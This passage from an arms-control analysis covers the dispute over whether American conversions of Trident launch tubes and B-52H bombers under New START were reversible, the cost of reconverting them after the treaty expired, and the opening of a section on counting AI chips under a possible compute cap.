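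An inspector can check the methods in the first two columns without knowing how the launch system works. The inspector measures the space inside the tube and compares it with the size of a known missile, much as an inspector could measure the short weapons bays of the B-1. To check the third method, an inspector must know which parts a launch requires, see that they are gone and trust that no substitute would work. Only the owner knows the system well enough to be sure.

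Shrinking a tube also has a weakness, because the treaty measured the tube against the smallest submarine missile the owner deployed. If the owner later introduced a shorter or narrower missile, the tube might hold it. This was a remote concern for the United States, which had only the Trident II at sea, because a new submarine missile takes many years to develop and the other side would see the flight tests.

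The table omits the third permitted method, a procedure the owner devises, because its cost and permanence are not fixed. This method was useful for boats like those that carry the RSM-54, which lack the obvious component to remove. Of the three methods, it also left inspectors most dependent on the owner's explanation.

Vaddi and Acton conclude that the United States chose its method for the Trident boats in good faith but could probably have avoided the controversy by treating those tubes like the ones on the SSGNs. They propose that a future treaty allow only conversions that make a tube too short or too narrow to hold a missile. Inspectors would confirm the change by looking into the tube from the deck. When they picked a missile to inspect on a submarine, they could also examine every converted tube on that boat, whereas New START let them choose only one. The United States would have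 to convert the 56 Trident tubes again to meet this standard or accept that they count as launchers.

That second conversion would be useful for only a limited time, because the Navy plans to start replacing the Ohio class in 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019). Vice Admiral Wolfe, the head of the Navy's strategic missile programme, told the Senate that the new Columbia-class boats will have 16 tubes each. A fleet of 12, the Navy's planned minimum, would have 192 tubes, 88 fewer than the United States kept under New START.

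## Russia's claim that the American conversions were reversible

By September 2017 the United States had converted 56 Trident launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers and removed them from the New START count. Russia objected that it could not confirm the conversions and that the United States could reverse them, so all 97 should still count. The two governments argued about this for the rest of the treaty's life and settled only part of the dispute.

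### What Russia wanted in 2009

Russian concern about spare American launchers is older than New START. According to the PIR Center, whose account relies largely on leaked American diplomatic cables, Russian negotiators in 2009 worried more about the 14 Trident submarines than about empty silos. Each submarine then had 24 tubes, and Russian military experts estimated that the fleet's missiles could carry more than 2,000 warheads.

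Russia therefore pressed for a limit on all launchers, loaded or empty. It proposed a limit of 600, and the United States proposed 850. The American delegation had at first resisted any such limit. Its head, Rose Gottemoeller, argued that putting extra warheads on missiles took a long time, so Russian satellites would give ample warning.

The Russian delegation said that permanently converting or eliminating bombers was the best way to prevent a sudden build-up. It argued that "warheads cannot fly on their own", so removing the aircraft mattered more than counting the weapons in storage.

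The treaty Russia signed limits all launchers but does not require conversions to be permanent. This weakens Russia's legal case, since it had raised the idea of permanence and then accepted a text without it. But the record also shows that Russia raised the concern before 2018.

### From the first exhibitions to a public complaint

Russian inspectors saw the first converted bomber in 2015. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* identifies it as aircraft 61-1021 of the 307th Bomb Wing. Inspectors also examined the converted tubes on one submarine, the *West Virginia*. Neither visit persuaded the Russian government that the conversions were irreversible, but for some time it complained only in private. In 2017, as Pavel Podvig understood it, the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued one.

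Russia made its objection public on 5 February 2018, the deadline for the reductions. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia said that it had met the limits itself but could not confirm that the United States had made the converted tubes and bombers "incapable" of using nuclear weapons. It also accused the United States of arbitrarily renaming some silos to keep them out of the count.

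Russia's tone was fairly mild at first, but it hardened within weeks. By April, Vladimir Ermakov, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, was saying Russia would discuss extending the treaty only once the United States fully complied with it again. The ministry also said that year that the United States had reached the treaty's limits partly through "manipulations", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

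In July 2018, Vladimir Putin gave Donald Trump a paper at their summit in Helsinki. According to the Congressional Research Service, the paper proposed extending New START after the two sides had resolved "existing problems" in carrying out the treaty.

In August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia could not verify that the conversions were irreversible, according to Interfax's *U.S. may rearm some strategic delivery vehicles reequipped under New START*. He warned that the United States could quickly put up to 2,000 warheads back on the converted launchers and bombers.

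Ryabkov's figure looks too high. A Trident II carries up to eight warheads, so the 56 tubes would add at most 448. If each of the 41 bombers carried 20 nuclear cruise missiles, they would add 820. The total is 1,268, which assumes that every bomber could fly, although about a quarter were in storage or lost. Ryabkov had also changed the complaint to a stricter standard, "irreversible", which does not appear in the treaty. In February, Russia had used the treaty's word, "incapable".

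American officials mostly spoke as if there were no dispute. At a Senate hearing on 18 September, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson testified that both countries had confirmed in February that they complied with the central limits. This was true only in that each country had vouched for itself. Thompson's opening statement left out the Russian objection, according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Status of U.S.–Russia Arms Control Efforts* (2020). Three weeks later, the Russian Foreign Ministry said of the latest American figures, "We cannot verify that" (TASS, 2018).

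Some news reports described the conversions inaccurately. The Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018), for example, described both the tubes and the bombers as re-equipped for conventional weapons. Only the bombers were, because the Navy had disabled and closed the tubes.

### From 800 to 901

The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. Adding back the 56 tubes and 41 bombers gives 897. Adding the four silos that Russia said the United States had renamed gives 901, about 13% over the limit. The true figure would be 900, because the Air Force had lost one of the 41 bombers in an accident, and items lost in accidents leave the count anyway.

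The other two limits were a smaller problem. An empty tube does not count as deployed, so the 56 tubes affected only the limit of 800. The bombers would have counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and each would have added one to the warhead count. The table assumes that all 41 bombers count as deployed. The declared figures come from the Arms Control Association, from *New START data as of September* (2021) and from the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023).

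| Date | Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | With the 41 bombers | Warheads (limit 1,550) | With the 41 bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 652 | 693 | 1,350 | 1,391 |
| March 2021 | 651 | 692 | 1,357 | 1,398 |
| September 2021 | 665 | 706 | 1,389 | 1,430 |
| September 2022 | 659 | 700 | 1,420 | 1,461 |

Even if Russia was right about the bombers, the United States stayed well below the warhead limit and close to the limit of 700. It may not have exceeded 700 even in September 2021, because bombers under repair counted as non-deployed. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about the limit of 800.

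The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, argued that Russia's demands would have required the United States to give up several Trident submarines and most of its nuclear bombers, or a comparable number of land-based missiles. The United States would have had to make cuts on that scale if it had left the conversions as they were and made up the difference from weapons in service. Four submarines with 24 counted tubes each, for example, have 96 in total.

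But the United States could have given up less by shortening or narrowing the 56 tubes, a method that Russia had already accepted on the four SSGNs, the submarines converted to carry cruise missiles. That would have brought the total from 901 to 845. Filling in 45 of the 50 silos that the Air Force was keeping empty but in working order would have brought it to 800. The United States would have paid for more shipyard work and lost most of its reserve silos, but it would have kept every submarine and nearly all of its deployed weapons.

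### The four training silos

The four silos, which crews use for training, are at the three American ICBM bases, with two at F.E. Warren. Under START I, the United States had declared them as "silo training launchers". Under New START, it called them "training silos" and left them out of its declarations. Russia pointed out that the treaty had no such category.

New START counts silo training launchers, which it defines as full-scale silo launchers for training. The United States argued that the four silos were only replicas and could not launch a missile, so they were not full-scale launchers. Podvig mostly agreed, though he thought the United States should show why it had stopped treating them as launchers.

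The word "full-scale" does little to resolve the dispute, because a replica can be full-size. The word "launcher" supports the American side better, since a shaft that cannot launch anything is hard to call a launcher. Still, the United States had declared the same silos under the earlier treaty, so it was reasonable for Russia to ask what had changed. A visit could probably have answered the question, and F.E. Warren had once offered a public tour of its training silo.

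The four silos had almost no military importance, but they mattered because the United States had declared a total of exactly 800 launchers. One more launcher of any kind would have put it over the limit.

### The letter to Congress

In December 2018, Russia took the unusual step of sending an unsigned letter directly to American lawmakers. According to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), Russia warned in the letter that the conversion problem might, in the worst case, prevent an extension of New START after 2021.

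The letter listed the changes to the B-52H. Russia argued that the United States could quickly put the missing parts back. It also complained that it had seen only the first converted bomber and had no good way to verify that the other 40 had received the same changes. The second complaint is weaker, because New START gave inspectors a 30-day window after each conversion and let them look at converted bombers on later visits to a joint base. Inspectors could have seen many more than one of the bombers this way, though not every one every year.

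Russia also used the letter to dismiss American concerns about its launchers for testing prototype missiles, about a silo version of the Yars mobile missile, and about whether the modernised Tu-22M3M bomber should count as a heavy bomber. It argued that several of its new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, fell outside New START and had less to do with the treaty than the converted American tubes and bombers did. The War Zone concluded that Russia was using its own grievance to make possible Russian violations look less serious.

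### The American case

The United States relied mainly on the wording of the treaty, which required that a converted item be unable to perform its former function but not that the change be permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019) takes the same view and adds that Russia had agreed to these rules. The United States was right on this point, and the negotiating record supports its position.

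The United States could also point to the Protocol's list of methods, which includes removing components that a tube needs for a launch. This passage led Podvig to soften his view in April 2018. He accepted that removing a gas generator was as valid an option as pouring concrete, and concluded that Russia's point might not be as strong as he had thought, but that "there is still a point there".

Russia's point still has some merit, because using a listed method does not guarantee the result. According to the State Department's article-by-article analysis of New START, every conversion must pass the general test of incapability and confirmation, whatever the method. An owner that removed a listed part but gave inspectors no way to confirm the removal would still fail the test.

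The argument from the list is even weaker for bombers. The two listed methods concern the equipment that holds and releases weapons, and the changes to the B-52H's switch and wiring do not clearly fit either one. According to Vaddi and Acton, the United States refused to remove the attachment points for nuclear weapons because conventional weapons use them too. It may therefore have relied on the third option, a procedure of its own, which the treaty also allowed. In that case, the United States could not claim that Russia had approved the method in advance.

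American officials also argued that Russia could check the conversions for itself. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) maintains that the United States had declared and demonstrated its procedures and exhibited the results, that Russia had the right to inspect the converted items, and that it was "up to Russia to do so". If the Navy had put a gas generator back and removed the closure, an inspector who picked that tube would have noticed.

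This argument was somewhat persuasive while inspections continued, although inspectors had a modest chance of finding a single restored submarine. It became much weaker when inspections stopped in March 2020. It also applies only to restored tubes that look different from converted ones. An inspector who cannot see past the closure can confirm only that it is in place and has to trust the United States about what lies beneath it.

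One can also argue from the treaty's text by comparing conversion with elimination. To eliminate a tube under New START, an owner only had to remove the hatches, the fairings and any gas generators. If the treaty accepted that as permanent removal, it would be odd to demand more of a conversion.

The comparison shows that New START set a low standard for physical destruction, but it doesn't account for how visible the result was. A submarine without hatches and fairings looks different from above and cannot go on patrol. But a Trident submarine with four converted tubes still goes to sea with 20 working ones, and satellite images cannot show whether a tube under a closed hatch is disabled. The elimination rule was lenient about what remained inside the boat partly because the changes outside were so easy to verify.

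The United States also reviewed its own compliance. According to the U.S. State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020), the country met all its arms control obligations in 2019 and carefully reviewed any concern that another country formally raised. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it was unlikely to persuade Russia because the party under suspicion carried it out.

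### The Russian case

Russia based its legal argument on the clause that conversion must allow the other side to "confirm the results". In the broad version of this argument, reported by Vaddi and Acton, an item stopped counting only once Russia had accepted the procedure. The text does not support this. The State Department's analysis describes a party confirming the results with its satellites, its inspectors or both, and never makes the count depend on that party's approval.

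The narrower version of Russia's claim is much stronger. If inspectors are the ones who confirm a conversion, they need access to the relevant evidence. New START's inspection rules let them check that launch components were missing from a converted tube, but according to Vaddi and Acton, the United States was unwilling to allow this. If that is right, the United States withheld access that the rules appear to grant, and Russia had good grounds for saying it could not confirm the conversion.

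It is unclear from the public record whether this was a violation. The two governments may have agreed at the first exhibition on a list of distinguishing features that covered only the closure, but they have not published those records. In 2023 the State Department described Russia's right as one to confirm the conversions "as the United States exhibited them". That wording would limit later inspections to what the exhibition had shown, which hints at an agreement of this kind.

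Russia also had the practical argument that a refittable tube was in effect an empty launcher. New START already counted 40 empty tubes on two submarines in overhaul. A submarine in dry dock with its reactor open may be many months from firing a missile. A converted tube is on a submarine with a trained crew and a working launch system, so it could conceivably be ready sooner than the tubes in overhaul that the treaty counted.

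The comparison is fair as military analysis, but New START did not classify launchers by how soon they could fire. An empty tube counted until its owner had completed a listed or notified procedure. Russia might have won the argument if negotiators had based the rule on the time needed to restore a launcher.

Vaddi and Acton thought the United States would probably have raised the same objections if the positions had been reversed. They seem right, at least about the tubes. The American method was probably lawful, but it left Russia with too little to look at.

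### Offers and counter-offers

By the time of the December 2018 letter, the United States had offered Russia a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to return the converted B-52Hs to their nuclear role. It had also offered to let Russian officials look more closely at the steel plate that sealed the converted tubes. Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but asked for additional measures.

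The declaration would have made a reversal more embarrassing, but it gave no evidence about the aircraft. It also described present intentions, which a later administration could have changed. The closer look at the plate was more useful, because it might have let inspectors judge how hard the plate would be to remove. But it did not address Russia's other complaint, about what the plate concealed.

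Russia proposed that the United States keep the converted bombers at bases with no nuclear infrastructure. A restored bomber would then have had to move to another base before crews could load it with nuclear weapons, and satellites might have detected the move. The United States rejected the proposal, which would have required it to give up its treaty right to base converted and nuclear-armed B-52Hs together.

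Vaddi and Acton read the proposal as a tacit admission by Russia that no technical change to the aircraft would satisfy it. If so, more work on the wiring would not have ended the dispute over the bombers. The tubes were different because an inspector could, in principle, look inside one.

In September 2019, Ryabkov said that Russia had given the United States its ideas for resolving the dispute and was willing to discuss others, according to Interfax's *Moscow ready to discuss with U.S. different solutions to New START issue*. TASS's *Senior Russian diplomat notes progress in discussions on US-made Trident II missiles* reports that he confirmed "some progress" on the Trident launchers in an interview a year later. He gave no details and said that the pandemic was making it hard to set a date for the next BCC meeting.

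Before February 2023, the two sides reached what the U.S. State Department called a "mutual understanding" on additional voluntary measures for the tubes. They have not published the details. *Russia officially suspends New START treaty, State spox says* (Leone, 2023) reports that Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart said the measure needed only a Russian inspection of the launchers to show whether it met Russia's concerns. This suggests the measure gave inspectors better access rather than requiring the Navy to convert the tubes again.

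Russia never tried it out. Russia had last announced an inspection visit to the United States on 25 February 2020, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The two countries had no comparable understanding on the bombers. In December 2023, the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, still listed the bombers as a matter for the BCC to take up again.

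### Extension without a settlement

Russia at first tied the extension of New START to the conversion dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said in March 2019 that Russia would not discuss an extension until the United States had dealt with Russia's concerns. By November 2019, Ryabkov was offering an extension of less than five years if the United States was uncomfortable with the full term. Putin later proposed extending the treaty without conditions, though Russia still declined to say that the United States was in full compliance.

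The two governments extended the treaty in February 2021 without resolving the dispute. Three months later, the Russian Foreign Ministry published the latest treaty figures and repeated its complaint about the 56 tubes, the 41 bombers and the four silos (Mccurdy 2021, *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses U.S. of misleading data*). It did so again with the September figures. The United States kept declaring 800, and Russia kept exchanging data and notifications. For about four years after its first public complaint, Russia objected to the conversions but still treated the treaty as worth keeping.

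### How the complaint became a "material breach"

The war in Ukraine changed this. After Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, the two sides planned a November session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Egypt, which would have been their first in a year. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos 2023) reports that Russia called it off at the last minute, on orders from the highest "political level". The State Department maintained that the agenda included every topic Russia had asked for. If so, Russia gave up a chance to pursue its complaint in the treaty's own forum.

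In January 2023, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the session. Russia replied on 8 February. Its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) accused the United States of excluding "over 100" weapons from the count, some by converting them and some by renaming them, which fits the total of 101. The statement argued that the number was extremely important because the treaty balanced the two forces "to within one weapon".

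On 21 February, the day Putin announced the suspension, the Russian Foreign Ministry went further and declared the United States in "material breach" (*Russia suspends START treaty*, 2023). A material breach is a violation that defeats a treaty's basic purpose. The United States had used the same term in 2019, when it suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty because of a Russian missile.

Besides the conversions, the Russian ministry's statement cited American support for Ukraine, Ukrainian attacks on Russian bases, missile defence, and the nuclear forces of Britain and France. The ministry said that Russia could reverse its decision if the United States worked toward "general de-escalation", but it did not ask for a change to any submarine or bomber.

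The United States called the accusation a baseless attempt at distraction and again invited Russia to send inspectors. On 1 June 2023 it withdrew the invitation as a countermeasure to Russia's suspension of the treaty, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearance for their aircraft. It offered to restore both if Russia returned to compliance, but in the meantime American officials could no longer answer Russian doubts by offering an inspection.

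### A real complaint and a bargaining chip

Some analysts treat the complaint mainly as a political tool. Kristensen, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2019, described it as part of the "ongoing bickering" between the two governments, along with American complaints about new Russian weapons. Bugos quotes Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought Russia had probably used New START in 2023 to try to stop American support for Ukraine. Bugos also quotes Andrey Baklitskiy, who called Russia's suspension of the treaty a political decision.

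The timing of Russia's public objection is often cited as evidence for this view, but it is weak evidence. The United States announced its plan for the tubes in 2014, and Russia did not object publicly until 2018, though it had complained in private before then. Russia also could not judge the method until it had seen a converted tube, and the limits did not take effect until February 2018.

Russia's later conduct is more telling. It made resolving the issue a condition for extending the treaty, then dropped the condition without getting what it had asked for. The tubes and bombers did not change between February 2018 and February 2023, and the United States had by then agreed to extra measures on the tubes. Yet Russia went from saying it could not confirm the conversions to alleging a material breach.

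The United States could also have expanded its force more quickly by loading more warheads onto its deployed Trident missiles than by restoring the converted tubes. If the *Alaska*'s load of about 4.4 warheads per missile was typical, the 240 deployed missiles had room for some 860 more warheads, while restoring all 56 tubes would have added at most 448. Podvig similarly remarked that the United States had a sizeable capacity to add warheads with or without the converted tubes.

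However, Russia had asked for permanent bomber conversions in 2009, years before it had an extension to bargain over. It made specific proposals, acknowledged progress when there was some, and objected to a real gap in what its inspectors could see. The United States is unlikely to have agreed to extra measures on the tubes if it thought the complaint had no merit.

Russia probably meant the complaint sincerely and also found it useful. Until 2021 it mostly acted as though it wanted a better answer, particularly on the tubes. By 2023 it had other reasons for leaving the inspection system, and the unsettled dispute gave it a legal argument for doing so.

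## What it takes to reverse the conversions now that New START has expired

While New START was in force, the United States could restore a converted bomber or launch tube only if it declared the item again and stayed within the limits. That restriction ended on 5 February 2026. By then, American officials and lawmakers had begun to discuss openly what it would take to restore the weapons, and their statements give some idea of the money, time and visible activity required.

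The public figures cover the 30 conventional-only B-52Hs in active service and the 56 disabled tubes on the 14 Trident submarines.

### The bombers

The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost about $4.5 million, or about $150,000 per aircraft (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). The estimate followed proposals in Congress to reconvert the bombers once the treaty limits ended.

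The published figure has no breakdown. Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, would not describe the work except to call it "relatively easy" and say that the Air Force knew how to do it. The money probably covers the parts and labour to reinstall the switch, connectors and other small items that crews had removed. It is too little to include new missiles or secure storage for them. The Air Force already has both for its 46 nuclear B-52Hs, as well as trained crews, so the extra cost of adding 30 aircraft may be fairly low.

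TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* recalls that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, thought reconversion would cost "a great deal of money". Smith opposed the proposal and gave no figure. He was speaking in June 2024, some weeks before the Air Force's estimate of $4.5 million became public. He may have had wider costs in mind, since he also warned that the work could interrupt the B-52 modernisation programme. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be 1% of the $4.5 billion that Congress later provided to expand production of the new B-21 bomber.

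The Air Force has not published a time per aircraft, so the length of the work is harder to estimate. Knight said crews could probably do it during planned depot maintenance, the major overhauls bombers go through at a repair centre. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who ran the bomber programmes, added that the Air Force usually sets the depot schedule two years in advance and would have to adjust it.

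The Air Force took about 18 months to convert 41 bombers. At that pace, which is only a rough guide, it would need about 13 months to restore 30. It could presumably work faster in a crisis if it was willing to disrupt other maintenance.

Congress allowed much longer. Section 1626 of the defence act that Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2024 authorises the Secretary of the Air Force to reconvert the bombers after New START ends. According to Scappatura and Tanter, the process had to begin by 7 March 2026, 30 days after the treaty expired, and finish by the end of 2029. They call reconversion "Congressionally-mandated" in their introduction but later explain that the authority is discretionary, which is also how TWZ reads the act. It is unclear whether the Air Force would need new legislation to start after the March deadline, and whether the act covers the ten converted bombers in storage.

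Restored bombers would also need AGM-86B cruise missiles, and Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that about 500 are assigned to the B-52 force. The 46 nuclear bombers can carry up to 920, so they already have room for every missile. Another 30 aircraft would let the Air Force spread its missiles across more bombers and replace any bombers it lost, but it would need more missiles before it could launch more than it can now. A replacement for the AGM-86B is in development.

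### The submarine tubes

U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), part of the July 2025 budget reconciliation law, provides $62 million "to convert Ohio-class submarine tubes to accept additional missiles". The Pentagon could not commit the money before 1 March 2026, 24 days after New START expired, and has until 30 September 2029 to use it.

The law does not specify how many tubes the $62 million is for. If it is for all 56, it comes to about $1.1 million per tube, which looks low because the planning figures for disabling the tubes worked out to roughly $2.7 million to $5.4 million each. Reopening a tube means removing the steel closure, installing a new gas generator and testing the system, and it is not obvious why this would cost less than the original work. At the earlier prices, $62 million would pay for only 11 to 23 tubes, or about three to six submarines.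 The appropriation may therefore be a first instalment, and $1.1 million per tube is more likely a minimum than a good estimate.

The Navy has not published a timetable for reopening the tubes. It disabled the last 20 in six months, with only two of the five submarines in dry dock for refuelling, so reopening them might not require a dry dock either. Testing a tube for launch could take longer than disabling it, however.

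The Navy could also do the work during maintenance it has already planned. Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM* reports that the replacement Columbia class is 16 months late. It also reports testimony by Admiral Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, that the Navy would maintain existing Ohio-class boats to extend their service lives.

Filling the tubes may be harder than reopening them. In April 2026, Wolfe told the House Armed Services Committee that building more of the current Trident missiles "is not practical", because some parts are obsolete and the industrial base is weak (*FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, 2026). The next version will not reach the fleet until 2039. The Navy could load spare missiles into some of the reopened tubes, but it also needs missiles for flight tests and for the first Columbia-class submarines, which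 it will begin to arm in fiscal year 2030.

Reopening the tubes would also help only until the Ohio class retires. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, is concerned that the 12 Columbia-class submarines planned as replacements will have 43% fewer tubes in total than the Ohio boats originally had. Senators have raised the idea of building 16 instead, according to Defense One (2026). The four extra submarines would have 64 tubes, slightly more than the Navy disabled under New START, but they would take years to build.

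### Ordered, funded or only possible

By December 2026, the United States had taken legal and financial steps toward reconversion, but there was no public sign that work had begun.

| | B-52H bombers | Trident tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from Congress | Authority to reconvert, December 2024 | Money for the purpose, July 2025 |
| Funding | The nuclear forces section of the July 2025 law does not name the B-52 | $62 million; it is unclear whether the Navy has spent any |
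| Order to begin | None made public | None made public |
| Latest known state | 30 of 76 active bombers still conventional-only in early 2026 | 20 working tubes per submarine in October 2026 |

The Air Force presents the decision as the President's. General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in June 2025 that the command was "ready and prepared to execute" an order for more capacity. After the treaty expired, a spokesperson told TWZ that the command could convert the entire B-52 fleet "if directed by the President". The spokesperson also declined to comment on the posture of the command's forces, so the Air Force might not announce such an order.

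Congress has kept up some pressure. In 2023 a commission it had set up to review nuclear strategy recommended planning to reconvert some B-52Hs and open the closed Trident tubes. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 again requires annual briefings on what the Pentagon has done about the recommendations, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* finds this act less strident than the previous year's.

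The money for reopening the tubes may also have had a political purpose. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writing for War on the Rocks, listed it among the signals that the Trump administration was committed to nuclear modernisation. Funding the work can send that signal even if the government later decides not to reopen any tubes.

### Talks and informal restraint

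In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said in October that this "sounded like a good idea" but had changed his mind by January. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

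American experts had disagreed about the offer two days earlier at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, argued for accepting it. She feared that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles, and thought that the United States could keep preparing to do the same while both sides observed the limits. Putin had offered to keep only the numerical limits, and retired Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of Strategic Command, would not recommend an extension unless inspections and other verification resumed.

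Gottemoeller also testified that the United States was able to confirm Russian deployments with its national technical means after Russia suspended its participation. Her testimony is reassuring about missiles and launchers, but less so about the warheads they carry.

Reconverting the bombers or the tubes would put at risk Russia's February 2026 promise to stay within the limits as long as the United States does. Under New START's rules, reconverting the 30 active B-52Hs would raise the declared American total from 800 launchers and bombers to 830. Reconverting the 56 tubes instead would raise it to 856, and reconverting both would raise it to 886, the U.S. total in April 2014. The United States could make room for the bombers by destroying 30 of the 50 silos it keeps empty, but destroying all 50 would still leave it six short of offsetting the tubes.

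Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), but there are still no negotiations on limits. Trump told Reuters on the flight home that a deal would be "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026).

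No formal or informal agreement now requires the United States to leave the converted bombers and launch tubes as they are. If it is not reversing the conversions, the reason may be cost, other priorities or a shortage of missiles rather than a wish to reassure Russia.

### What the figures say about Russia's complaint

American evidence now strongly supports Russia's claim that the bomber conversions were reversible. Air Force officials considered reversing them easy and estimated that it would cost $150,000 per aircraft, which is very little for a strategic bomber. Mark Gunzinger, the former B-52 pilot, described the conversions as "a hedge against future uncertainty", which suggests that the option to reverse them was part of their appeal.

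The evidence for the tubes is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Congress evidently believed that the Navy could reopen them and that $62 million would pay for a useful part of the work, but the Navy has not published its own estimate.

None of this shows that the United States broke the treaty, because New START set no minimum cost for reversing a conversion. Both American laws also put off any reconversion until after the treaty expired.

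Russia had also claimed that the United States could reverse the conversions quickly, but the evidence is mixed. Reconverting a single bomber might take very little time, but the Air Force expected to reconvert the fleet during maintenance, which is scheduled two years ahead. Sergei Ryabkov's figure of up to 2,000 extra warheads looks even less realistic now. The United States would need hundreds more cruise missiles to fill the bombers, and it cannot readily build more Trident missiles for the tubes.

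A cheap reversal is less dangerous if the other side can see it coming, so visibility matters as well as cost and time. Undoing the refit of the four SSGNs would be conspicuous. Reversing the conversions on the 14 Trident submarines would be much harder to detect, because the submarines go in for maintenance anyway and closed hatches hide their tubes from satellites. Restoring a B-52H's wiring would be just as hard to see, although the Air Force might openly put back the antennas that distinguish a nuclear bomber.

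| | Money | Time | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 active B-52Hs | About $150,000 each | About 13 months at the pace of the original conversions; the 2024 act allows nearly four years | Visits to a depot, which are routine; antennas on the rear fuselage, if the Air Force restores them |
| 56 Trident tubes | At least $1.1 million each, if the appropriation is a fair guide | No published timetable; the last 20 took six months to disable | Maintenance periods, but not the inside of a tube |

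Most of the warning that conversions might be reversed has so far come from American politics. Russia could read about the plan for the bombers more than a year before New START expired, and about the funding for the tubes seven months before. A government that kept its defence budget secret could prepare similar work while giving far less notice.

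## Ways to take AI chips out of a compute cap

No compute cap is in force as of December 2026, and the politics are unpromising. In September, Donald Trump rejected an AI industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models. The executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). In October, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) was still discussing how the United States might persuade China to accept a deal. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

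Existing rules on computing power have purposes other than capping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Act does not limit how many chips those developers own. American export rules control who may buy AI chips, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a November 2026 rule tightened them for data centres abroad. An owner gains nothing under either set of rules by getting rid of a chip, so neither needed a procedure for it.

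The options for removing chips from a compute cap therefore come from draft agreements, engineering proposals and a few commercial precedents, and no two governments have tried any of them with each other.

### What a cap would count

Some proposals would limit computation instead of hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft that Andrea Miotti helped to write, would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model with a limit on how fast the finished system may run. Limits like these require monitoring what chips do, but they don't count chips, so they don't need a rule for when a chip stops counting.

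*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps, and require every group of AI chips above a certain size to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft does not cap the total number of chips, but the unit it uses to count them would suit such a cap.

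That unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The draft multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives the H100 a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about the same in either format. Monitoring would begin above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

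To be useful for training large models, a chip needs speed, enough fast memory to hold its share of the model, fast links to other chips, and electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100s, or roughly a kilowatt per chip. An owner could stop a chip from training large models by limiting any of these four, and a cap that measures only one leaves room to exploit the others.

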